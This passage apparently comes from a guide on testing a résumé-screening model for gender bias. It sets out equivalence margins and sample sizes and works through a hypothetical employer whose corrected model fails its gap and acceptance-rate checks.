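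3. Accept the correction only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin in each of these settings.
4. Compare accuracy and acceptance rates with those of the original system.
5. Repeat the test after every change to the model or the prompt.

The margin should reflect how a gap would affect applicants. With 5,000 applicants from each group, a 2-percentage-point gap means 100 fewer interviews for one group. The margin should be narrower if the model accepts few people, because the same gap is then a larger relative difference.

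Step 3 needs no correction for multiple tests because a system must pass in every setting, which makes it harder for a biased system to pass. This requirement also makes a fair system more likely to fail. With a 2-point margin, a 6% flip rate and 1,000 pairs, a system with no gap would pass in a given setting only about 47% of the time, rising to about 91% with 2,000 pairs.

A hypothetical employer's model accepts women 5 percentage points more often than men with the same résumés. The employer adds a correction and tests it on 1,000 new pairs of résumés. It also has recruiters label another 1,000 files as suitable or unsuitable without seeing the names.

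| Check | Limit set in advance | Original | Corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favour of women | Interval within ±2 points | 5.0 points | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) | Fail |
| Overall acceptance | Change of at most 3 points | 40% | 33% | Fail |
| Accuracy on labelled files | Interval for the fall stays below 3 points | 80.0% | 79.4% (a fall of 0.6, from −1.3 to 2.5) | Pass |

In the paired test, the corrected model accepted only the woman in 34 pairs and only the man in 26. The difference isn't significant (p ≈ 0.30), but the gap still fails to meet the margin because its interval extends to 2.3 points.

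A larger test might settle that question. If the employer ran 3,000 new pairs and got the same rates, the interval would be −0.1 to 1.7 points and the gap would pass. The employer should choose the number of pairs beforehand, because adding pairs until the interval fits would make it easier for a biased model to pass.

More pairs wouldn't fix the fall in acceptance. With the correction, the model rejects 7 more applicants in every 100. Accuracy barely changed because those extra rejections were wrong about as often as they were right. The employer could lower the cut-off for everyone until the model again accepts 40%, but different applicants would then be close to the cut-off, so the employer would have to repeat the whole test on new pairs.
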